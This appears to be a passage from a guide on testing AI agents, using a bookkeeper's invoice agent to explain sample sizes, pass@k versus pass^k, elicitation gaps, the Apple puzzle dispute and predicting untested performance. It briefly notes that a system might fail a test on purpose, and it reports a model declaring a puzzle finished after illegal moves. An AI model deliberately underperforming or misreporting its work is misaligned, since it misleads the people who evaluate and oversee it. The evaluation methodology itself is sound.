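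In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured ρ on two benchmarks and found very different values. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by filling in templates, ρ was about 0.74 for a small maths model. When Qiu repeatedly drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The standard error bars were no wider, so only 51% of the "95%" intervals contained the right score.

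The other benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. There ρ was only about 0.037, because tasks from the same project vary a lot. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from just two projects gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

At ρ = 0.74, ten invoices from one supplier would give as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and at ρ = 0.037, as much as 7.5. Invoices from a supplier that uses one standard form are probably closer to the maths templates. The formula is only a guide. On the maths problems, it predicted that concentrating the test would make the score 2.8 times as variable, but the measured figure was 3.5. The main reason for the difference is that 100 different templates were a large share of all those available, so those draws varied unusually little. A version of the formula that allowed for this predicted 3.49.

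A test drawn from one source can't measure how much sources differ, so ρ has to be estimated from other data. Qiu found that the public results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench predicted the extra variation for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Results from only three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well. A bookkeeper who tried a different agent last year could use that agent's results in the same way, though it is simpler to take one invoice from each of many suppliers.

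### More cases or more runs

AI agents often give different results when they repeat the same task, so a tester can also collect more data by running each case several times. This adds little work, because the bookkeeper doesn't have to prepare any new answers. But running ten invoices 20 times each reveals less about how the agent will handle new invoices than running 200 different invoices once each.

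Agents A and B from earlier both succeed 80% of the time. Agent A fails only on foreign-currency invoices, here a fifth of the total, and agent B fails at random. With ten random invoices and one run each, both scores have a standard error (the typical distance from the true rate) of 12.6 percentage points. Running each invoice twenty times cuts that to 2.8 points for agent B but leaves it unchanged for agent A, whose score depends entirely on how many of the ten invoices are in foreign currency. Two hundred different invoices, run once each, would reduce the standard error to 2.8 points for both agents.

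In practice, agents can be much closer to A than to B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 office tasks such as refunding part of an order or changing an employee's access rights. The agent talks to a simulated customer and edits records in a simulated company. It passes only if the final records match the correct ones exactly. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times.

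Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Running each task once would have given a standard error of about 2.1 points. The other 19 runs of each task, more than 9,600 in total, therefore made the estimate of its average only slightly more precise, but they did show which tasks it could do every time.

### At least once and every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability θ on each independent attempt, then

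pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k and pass^k = θ^k

The tester calculates pass@k and pass^k for each task and then averages over tasks. At k = 5, agent B has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%, while agent A scores 80% on both. Pass@k corresponds to the at-least-once claim and pass^k to something close to the every-time claim, and a single success rate does not show the difference.

When k is smaller than the number of runs, the tester can estimate pass^k and pass@k by counting groups of k runs. If an agent succeeded in 4 of 5 runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

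Two of the models on Thinkingbox had almost the same success rate on a single run and were otherwise very different.

| | Single run | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 of 507 | 68 of 507 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 of 507 | 231 of 507 |

Kimi-K3 had mixed results on about 80% of the tasks, solving them on some runs and failing them on others, which makes it resemble agent B. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only about 25%. A firm could find out which jobs Astra handles and give it only those, but Kimi-K3 would succeed at most jobs on some attempts and fail on others.

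The pass^20 figures are slightly too high. Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved in 19 of 20 runs still adds 0.36 to the total. They did this because counting only the tasks solved in every run gives zero for any task with a single failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Kimi-K3 solved 13% of tasks in all 20 runs, and Astra solved 46%.

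A high pass@20 is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. One analysis covered about 80,000 failed runs from 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed a record and finished normally, with no error in the last response from its tools. A user who retried until the agent reported success would often have stopped at a failure.

The tasks are invented and the customers are unusually cooperative, so the percentages won't transfer directly to a real office. Some of the inconsistency also comes from the test itself, because another language model plays the customer and words its replies differently each time, as real customers do.

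Other tests have found similar gaps. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten.

Vague instructions caused part of the problem. When the researchers rewrote the tasks with explicit success criteria, the share that this agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Removing randomness from models' word choices helped less reliably, improving results for two of the three smaller models they tried and worsening them for the third. The bookkeeper should therefore define "discrepancy" in the prompt before concluding that an agent is erratic.

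Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and also turned this randomness off where the model allowed it. Outcome consistency was still low for all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their results vary more.

Five runs tend to overstate consistency. Agent B's true score is 0.36, but its measured score over five runs would average 0.49, because it will sometimes succeed every time by luck. For a single invoice, five successes in five runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, by the same formula as before.

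### Choosing the number

A tester can settle the size of a test in a few steps, here worked through for faulty invoices.

1. Choose the highest failure rate that would be tolerable for each kind of case. Suppose the bookkeeper could live with an agent that misses 5% of faulty invoices.
2. Divide 3 by that rate. This gives 60 trials without a failure, or 59 by the exact formula. (At a tolerable rate of one in a million it would give three million, so very low rates need other methods.)
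3. Decide how many failures to allow, and look up the larger number of trials. At 8 faulty invoices a month, last year's files contain about 96, which is enough for 93 trials with one failure allowed but not for 124 with two.
4. Spread the cases over as many sources as possible. If several have to come from each source, multiply the number of trials by the design effect. With three invoices per supplier and a guess of 0.2 for ρ, 59 trials become 83.
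5. Run some of the cases several times and count those with mixed results. Don't add the repeats to the number of trials.
6. If the total is more than the firm can afford, work backwards. Twenty faulty invoices without a miss support a bound of 14%, and the bookkeeper should then plan for an agent that might miss one faulty invoice in seven.

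## What does a failed demonstration show?

Suppose the bookkeeper runs the 20-invoice test and the agent approves two of the ten faulty invoices, one more than the written pass mark allows. The vendor replies that the agent can do the job and that the bookkeeper must have used it badly. Vendors are sometimes right about this, though they have an obvious motive to say it.

### What a failure can refute

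If the vendor had claimed that the agent catches every faulty invoice, one clear miss would refute the claim. A miss is clear if the claim covers that invoice, the agent had the agreed prompt and files, and the answer key is right. The bookkeeper should check these conditions before complaining, because a typing error in the key can make a correct answer look like a miss.

The vendor only claimed 98% accuracy, though, and an agent that accurate would miss at least one of ten faulty invoices in about 18% of tests, at least two in 1.6%, and at least three in less than 0.1%. One miss is therefore weak evidence against the claim, but two are fairly strong evidence.

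No number of failures can refute the claim that an agent can do something at least once. After 20 failures in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is 14%, by the same formula that bounds the failure rate after 20 successes. An agent that succeeds 14% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

Failures make the claim less likely, as long as the attempts were good. Suppose the bookkeeper starts by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a capable agent would succeed on one attempt in ten, while an incapable one never would. Twenty independent failures lower that chance to about 11%. If a capable agent would succeed on only one attempt in a hundred, the same 20 failures lower it only to 45%.

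Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests for dangerous capabilities have a basic limit. A success shows that a system can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show that it can do no more. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in one security benchmark. A later project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% of the bugs at the first attempt and all of them when given several. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the comparison still holds because only the set-up changed.

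Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a system's best performance, including the prompts, tools, time and computing budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system can do and what a particular tester gets it to do. For GPT-4 Turbo on that benchmark, the gap was at least 66 percentage points.

### Other explanations for a failure

Poor elicitation is only one of several reasons why a capable system might fail a test. Most of them have a fairly cheap check.

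| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Bad luck | Run the case several more times and compare the number of failures with the claimed rate |
| Poor elicitation | Let the vendor or an experienced user write the prompt and choose the tools, then test on new cases |
| Too small a budget | Allow more time or computing and see whether the score rises |
| An output limit | Look for answers that break off, and ask for the answer in parts or in a shorter form |
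| An impossible task or a wrong score | Find at least one correct solution and run it through the scorer |
| A refusal | Read the output, and reword the request if something in it looks harmful |
| A case outside the claim | Compare the case with the written claim |

A system might also fail on purpose, which none of these checks reliably detects.

You can often tell quickly why a demonstration failed by reading the output. *BeyondBench* (2025) contains a failed attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at a disk-moving puzzle that takes 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at move 23, kept making illegal moves, and reported at move 63 that it had finished. The failure is good evidence that the model lost track of the disks, since it didn't refuse or run out of space.

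In some failed demonstrations, the model gives no answer rather than a wrong one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, declined to answer 75% of the questions in FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of reasoning. Allowing it to reason at length raised its accuracy by 50.3%. If a tester had marked the missing answers as wrong and stopped there, the low score would have reflected the reasoning setting more than the model's ability.

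### How far belief should fall

How much a failure shows depends on the quality of the test. The earlier example of Bayes' rule assumed that capable agents fail a fairly careful test 10% of the time and incapable ones fail it 70% of the time, so a failure lowered the probability that the agent was capable from 50% to 12.5%.

Now suppose the bookkeeper writes a vague prompt and gives the agent too little time. Capable agents fail this careless test 60% of the time and incapable ones 95%. After a failure, the probability that the agent is capable falls only from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.475), or 39%.

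Failing the careless test is weaker evidence of incapability than failing the careful test, even though more agents fail the careless one. Incapable agents fail it only about 1.6 times as often as capable ones, compared with 7 times as often for the careful test. A pass on the careless test would be good evidence of capability, raising belief to 89%, because incapable agents hardly ever pass under such poor conditions.

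As with passes, repeating the test may add little. A second, independent failure would lower belief from 39% to 29%. But suppose half of all hurried prompts are so bad that even a capable agent always fails, and it fails 20% of the time with the other half, which gives the same 60% failure rate overall. A second failure with the same prompt then lowers belief only to 37%, because if the prompt was bad the first time, it still is. It is better to fix the prompt before testing again.

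### Apple's puzzles

A 2025 dispute over four puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder step by step without changing the rules.

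In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never be placed on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a row, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

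Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't reason at length, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The models had no tools and had to list every move. A simulator checked the list, and one illegal move made the whole attempt fail.

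On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles but collapsed at nine. In River Crossing, accuracy had collapsed for most of the models by three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves.

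Two other results made the failures look more serious. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, though they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included a step-by-step algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop problem-solving skills that generalise beyond a certain level of complexity, and that current methods may face fundamental barriers.

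The experiment measured a success rate under particular conditions. Where a model failed all 25 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 11%, but even that would be too low to be of much use. The conclusion about fundamental barriers is much broader and depends on ruling out the other explanations.

### The reply and the replication

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. The comment's strongest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, as it did in the larger puzzles. The simulator had therefore marked models as failing at something impossible. Lawsen also pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just a valid one, though the scorer accepted any valid solution.

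Lawsen attributed the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi to the length of the answer. A Twitter user who repeated the test had found that a model stopped partway, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy.

The comment has serious weaknesses, most of which Lawsen admits. Claude Opus, an AI model, did most of the writing, and Lawsen thought it deserved to be first author. An early version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have filled the available space at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. At the corrected figure of 10 tokens a move, the longest solution that fits within the limit is for 12 disks, at about 41,000 tokens, since 13 disks would take about 82,000. Eight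 disks need only about 2,550, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

The test with programs had too few trials for firm statistics, and Lawsen gives no exact scores. It also tested something different. Shojaee and colleagues note that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a model could write one from memory.

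In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered the point about length by looking at where the errors came. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. A model that makes an illegal move that early has not run out of room for its answer. The researchers also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word choices, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so unlucky word choices probably don't explain the failures.

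They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They described these River Crossing puzzles only as less suitable for testing planning, but the puzzles have no solution. Their remaining evidence from River Crossing is that models already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with four or more disks and often making legal moves back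 and forth without progress.

In River Crossing, by contrast, when only solvable puzzles were used, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take around 200 moves. The hardest version was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few routes to a solution. Difficulty therefore didn't simply grow with size, as Apple had assumed it would in its design.

The replication supports Apple on the Tower of Hanoi and Lawsen on River Crossing, though tentatively, because ten failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. It also used a different model, so Claude and DeepSeek might have failed at three pairs for reasons specific to those models. But their failure can't reflect a general limit of reasoning models if Gemini solves much larger puzzles.

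Part of the disagreement is about what the claim means, so more trials can't settle it. "Can solve the Tower of Hanoi" could mean knowing a method that works for any number of disks, which the models could write down, or carrying out that method by hand for 255 moves, which they mostly couldn't do. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure the second ability, so they ruled out tools. A firm that needed the puzzle solved would let the model write and run a program.

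Later models did better on some versions of the task. In Lawsen's trials, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote working programs for 15 disks, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still couldn't reliably carry out the moves for eight. These models also date from 2025, so their failures are poor evidence about the strongest models now on sale. The Apple paper prints its prompts and rules, so anyone who wants to claim that current models fail at eight disks can easily rerun the test.

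### Old models and missing settings

Age is a problem for many published failures too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched an academic database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 were papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. A language model extracted the details from the titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. The researchers checked its work against a sample they had coded by hand.

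For each paper, they compared the best model it tested with the best model available at the time of the test. They scored the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models was growing by about 4 points a year.

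The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Most papers don't state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap shrank to 3.83 points if they assumed a full year and grew to 14.84 if they assumed no delay. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the gap was 3.52 points. It may be larger in the other papers, because researchers who report dates may also choose their models more carefully.

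The most common models were old. GPT-4o was the best model tested in 1,199 papers from 2025, and GPT-4 was the best in 1,148. These two were still the most common in early 2026. About 5% of the 2026 papers tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, though that includes many papers that only mention "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

Medical research shows the same trend in calendar time. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, the average age of the newest model named in a study rose from about 4 months at publication to 18. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old.

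Bin Tareaf and colleagues found little support for the idea that randomised trials lag behind because they take a long time. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, although this group included only 22 trials. The main difference was that 62% of the trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Half of the trials that named a model didn't specify the version well enough to identify it.

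A failure is even harder to interpret when a paper doesn't report the model's settings. Among papers on models that can reason at length, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts stated whether the model had access to them. Only about 1% of full texts reported every setting that applied. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from how the researchers set it up.

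About 52% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a class. A paper might report that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" when the researchers had tested one cheap model with a single plain prompt. The evidence would support a claim about that model's success rate under those conditions, but a doctor who read only the abstract could easily think the finding applied to every model on the market.

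The audit doesn't show that these findings are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, and a newer model might fail in the same way. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference. Old models are therefore a problem for the whole literature, though they probably matter more for reported failures, because a later model is more likely to gain an ability than to lose one.

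### Are failures over-read?

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. They look for shortcuts that could explain a model's success without competence, but when a model fails, they often conclude straight away that it lacks the competence. Psychologists who study people are more even-handed, since they know that an anxious student can fail an exam on material they understand.

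They call this mistake auxiliary oversight, meaning that the tester overlooks an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank, for example, used two methods to test whether models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was better English. The other was to measure directly which sentence the model treated as more probable. Models often did better on the direct measure, because answering a question about grammar takes more than sensitivity to grammar.

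Unequal test conditions can also make a system look less capable than it is. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

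Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state over a chosen number of rounds before producing a word. The model was given a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars that turned out to be too small, and had to decide which was "too big". After a few rounds it favoured the jars. With more rounds and nothing else changed, it switched to the glow sticks, which is correct.

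The obstacle can even be inside the model. Some small networks trained on a type of addition develop a general method while they still hold memorised answers to particular sums. For a time, these answers interfere with the method and cause errors on new sums.

These examples give good reason to treat a failure as only provisional evidence of incapacity. It is harder to decide whether a particular difficulty is an obstacle to showing the ability or part of the ability itself. Webb and colleagues found that language models did well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet and the models' scores dropped, which they took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without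 tools. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

Whether counting is an obstacle here depends on the claim. Counting is irrelevant to the claim that a model can see the analogy, but it matters to the claim that a model can solve such puzzles unaided. The same question divided Apple and Lawsen. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside the model to learn why it failed, but most testers can't do that with a commercial product. They can instead remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the score recovers, as Lampinen did.

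Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from a person's. An unfamiliar method of addition still counts as competence if it works on new sums, but a memorised table doesn't, because it covers only the sums it contains.

The bookkeeper has less reason to worry about hidden competence than a researcher does, because the firm only needs the agent to work under its own everyday conditions. The cause of a failure still matters because it might be easy to fix. If a clearer prompt solves the problem, the firm can adopt the prompt and test the agent again.

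### When every failure has an excuse

Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to know when they have elicited everything a model can do. Someone who claims that a system can do a task could therefore answer every failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked, and then no possible result would count against the claim. The defenders of the GT200 bomb detector made their claim untestable in the same way when they blamed its misses on tired handlers.

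The remedy is for the claimant to accept the conditions in advance and get a fixed number of attempts. The physicists who tested the GT200 in Mexico had the operators approve the room and limited them to 20 searches. Similarly, the vendor can write the prompt, choose the settings and practise on a separate batch of invoices before the test, then confirm in writing that the agent is ready.

After such an agreement, a failure is strong evidence. An agent with the claimed 98% accuracy rarely fails the 20-invoice test, while one with 80% accuracy usually does. If the bookkeeper had thought the two accuracies equally likely, a failure would lower the probability that the agent is 98% accurate from 50% to under 4%.

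The number of attempts has to be fixed because every extra attempt gives a mediocre agent another chance to pass. With three tests on fresh invoices, an agent with 80% accuracy would pass at least one about 37% of the time, compared with 14% for a single test. Two attempts are enough to protect a good agent from bad luck, since an agent with 98% accuracy would fail both about once in 1,000. But even two attempts raise the mediocre agent's chance to 26%, so the bookkeeper might prefer a single, larger test.

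The agreement should allow for real faults in the test, such as a wrong answer key or an invoice of a kind the claim doesn't cover. Whoever decides whether to exclude an invoice shouldn't know how the agent did on it, and the same rule should apply to invoices the agent got right. If the vendor later finds a better prompt, the agent may well succeed with it, but that is a new claim and needs a new test on invoices the vendor hasn't seen.

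People who claim that a system cannot do something should also state the conditions they tested it under. "This model can't find serious security flaws" is almost impossible to establish by testing, but others can check a claim like "Five specialists with two months, the best available tools and permission to retrain the model couldn't get it to find one." The specific claim is also more useful to someone worried about misuse. Barnett and Thiergart note that such a person needs to know whether the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. If the five specialists failed, an amateur working for a weekend would probably fail too, but a government with hundreds of specialists might succeed.

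## Who can predict success on tasks that were not tested?

Suppose the agent passes the agreed test on 20 domestic invoices. The firm also receives foreign invoices, credit notes and expense claims, and nobody has time to design a careful test for each. Before handing these over, the bookkeeper has to predict how well the agent would do, by judging from its work so far, using a statistical model built on past results, or asking the agent.

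### How to score a prediction

Predictions can be too optimistic on average, and they can also fail to separate the cases that will go well from those that won't. Suppose the agent would handle 60 of 100 documents correctly. Someone who predicts a 90% chance of success for every document is overconfident by 30 percentage points and doesn't help the firm choose which documents to hand over. Someone else predicts 95% for the 60 that will go well and 85% for the other 40. These predictions average 91%, so they are slightly more overconfident, but the firm could avoid every mistake by handing over only the documents rated above 90%.

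Researchers usually measure this second quality with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, so the first person above scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

### What people infer from one answer

People who see an AI system answer one question form beliefs about how it would answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function and measured it with an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey didn't name any model, and it drew its questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such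 as mathematics, law and logic. It produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

People didn't revise their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. The researchers therefore trained BERT to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and asked mostly about those. BERT predicted the changes better than larger and newer models, and well enough to show that people generalise in fairly regular ways.

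Vafa and colleagues write b(x | x′, f) for the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly, given its answer to question x′. They assume people use a model for the questions where this probability is high enough. A model's performance in use then depends on both what it can answer and what people decide to ask it.

A more capable model can do worse if its successes lead people to give it tasks it can't do. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user works out the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic. The same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus and gives it all three subjects, so it fails at single-variable calculus.

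Suppose one question comes up in each subject and a correct answer is worth $1. The first model answers one question and earns $1. The second answers two correctly and gets one wrong. If a mistake costs 50 cents, the second model earns $1.50 and is the better choice, but if a mistake costs $10, the second model loses $8.

Vafa and colleagues found this pattern when they combined real models' answers with their statistical model of people's beliefs. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when the consequences were serious, because a short interaction made people overconfident about the largest models, such as GPT-4. These results were calculated, since the participants never chose tasks for a model or faced the consequences of its mistakes. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer one could cause the same problem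 if its remaining mistakes fall where people don't expect them.

In 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini made an online quiz called *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. Players see a question, estimate how likely GPT-4 is to answer it correctly, and then see its answer. Anyone could play and the quiz covers only one model, so it is better as practice than as evidence of how well people in general make these predictions.

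### Do related tasks go together?

Much of this guessing relies on the assumption that a system that does well on some tasks in a field will do well on others. People who vibe-test a model on a few prompts make the same assumption. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested this assumption on 31 tables from areas such as finance, medicine and transport. A language model saw one row of a table with one entry missing and had to predict that entry. The researchers created 316 tasks by hiding different columns.

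Results varied widely within a single table. GPT-4o-mini often had an AUROC above 0.9 for one column and below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, for another. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variation in scores that lay between tables, was only 19% for GPT-4o-mini and about 13% for a small Llama model. When this share is low, testing requires fewer cases, but a good result on one task is weak evidence about the next task from the same source.

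Some columns are hard for anyone to predict, and this explains part of the variation. When Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the real answers, the share of variation that was between tables rose to 53% for GPT-4o-mini. So the model was better at some subjects than others, relative to what was possible. But the bookkeeper cares about the actual error rate, and the subject was a poor guide to that. These were small models from 2024 or before, and guessing missing data is an unusual job, so the figures may not apply to an agent that reads invoices. They are still a good reason to test such an agent on a few credit notes before assuming it can read those too.

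### Judging the benefit afterwards

People can misjudge an AI tool even after weeks of using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

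METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and in early 2026 it reported results that leaned towards a speed-up. It considered them unreliable because many programmers kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. But better tools wouldn't necessarily correct the programmers' mistake about their own speed.

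The firm can avoid this mistake by comparing how long invoices take with and without the agent. The bookkeeper could toss a coin for each of the next 40 invoices, use the agent only on heads, and record the time each invoice takes, including time spent checking the agent's work.

### Statistical models trained on past results

An assessor is a separate statistical model that predicts whether an AI system will get a particular case right. To build one, a tester runs the system on many cases with known answers, converts the text of each case into a list of numbers, and fits a model that links those numbers to success or failure. The assessor can then estimate the system's chance of success on a case it hasn't tried.

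The drawback is that every new system needs a new round of testing. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, reduce this work by reusing the results of earlier systems:

1. Collect the results of many earlier systems on the same large set of cases.
2. Pick a small number of those cases as a reference set.
3. Describe each system by which reference cases it got right and which it got wrong.
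4. Train one assessor to predict success from this description together with the text of a case.
5. Run the new system on the reference cases only, and let the assessor predict the rest.

The last step works even if nobody knows the right answer to the new case. The method is a bit like how a doctor who has seen many patients can predict a good deal about a new one from a few standard tests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried it on published results for 30 language models and on their own tests of OpenAI's models up to early 2024. When the new cases resembled the training data, the shared assessor did about as well as one built for the new model from a full round of tests. Choosing the reference cases at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods they tried. When the new cases came from a different distribution, every kind of assessor did clearly worse, and none was consistently best.

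An assessor would therefore help the firm mostly with documents like those it has already tested. It could help decide which of next month's domestic invoices a person should check, but it would be much less reliable on the first batch of expense claims. The bookkeeper also couldn't build an assessor alone, because that requires the results of many systems on the same cases, though a vendor with hundreds of customers might be able to.

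### Rating what a task demands

Average scores have a similar weakness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems, but that average predicts the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to fix this by describing what each question requires.

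The researchers wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's.

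The last two scales cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. One is how unusual the question is, since a system may have memorised a common one. The other is volume. Ten simple additions require no more skill than one, but a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

A tester runs a system on the rated questions and sees how its success rate falls as each demand rises. This gives the system an ability level on each scale. For example, with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is well above the second ability. Unlike most assessors, this method gives a reason for the predicted failure, which may suggest how to make the task easier.

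Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on the demand ratings to predict success on individual questions. Across 15 language models, it predicted success better than assessors that worked directly from the text. Its advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks, where the other assessors did badly. This is promising because predictions matter most for untested work, but an assessor can outperform weak methods and still not be accurate enough to rely on. The tests also used benchmark questions and models from early 2025 or before, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

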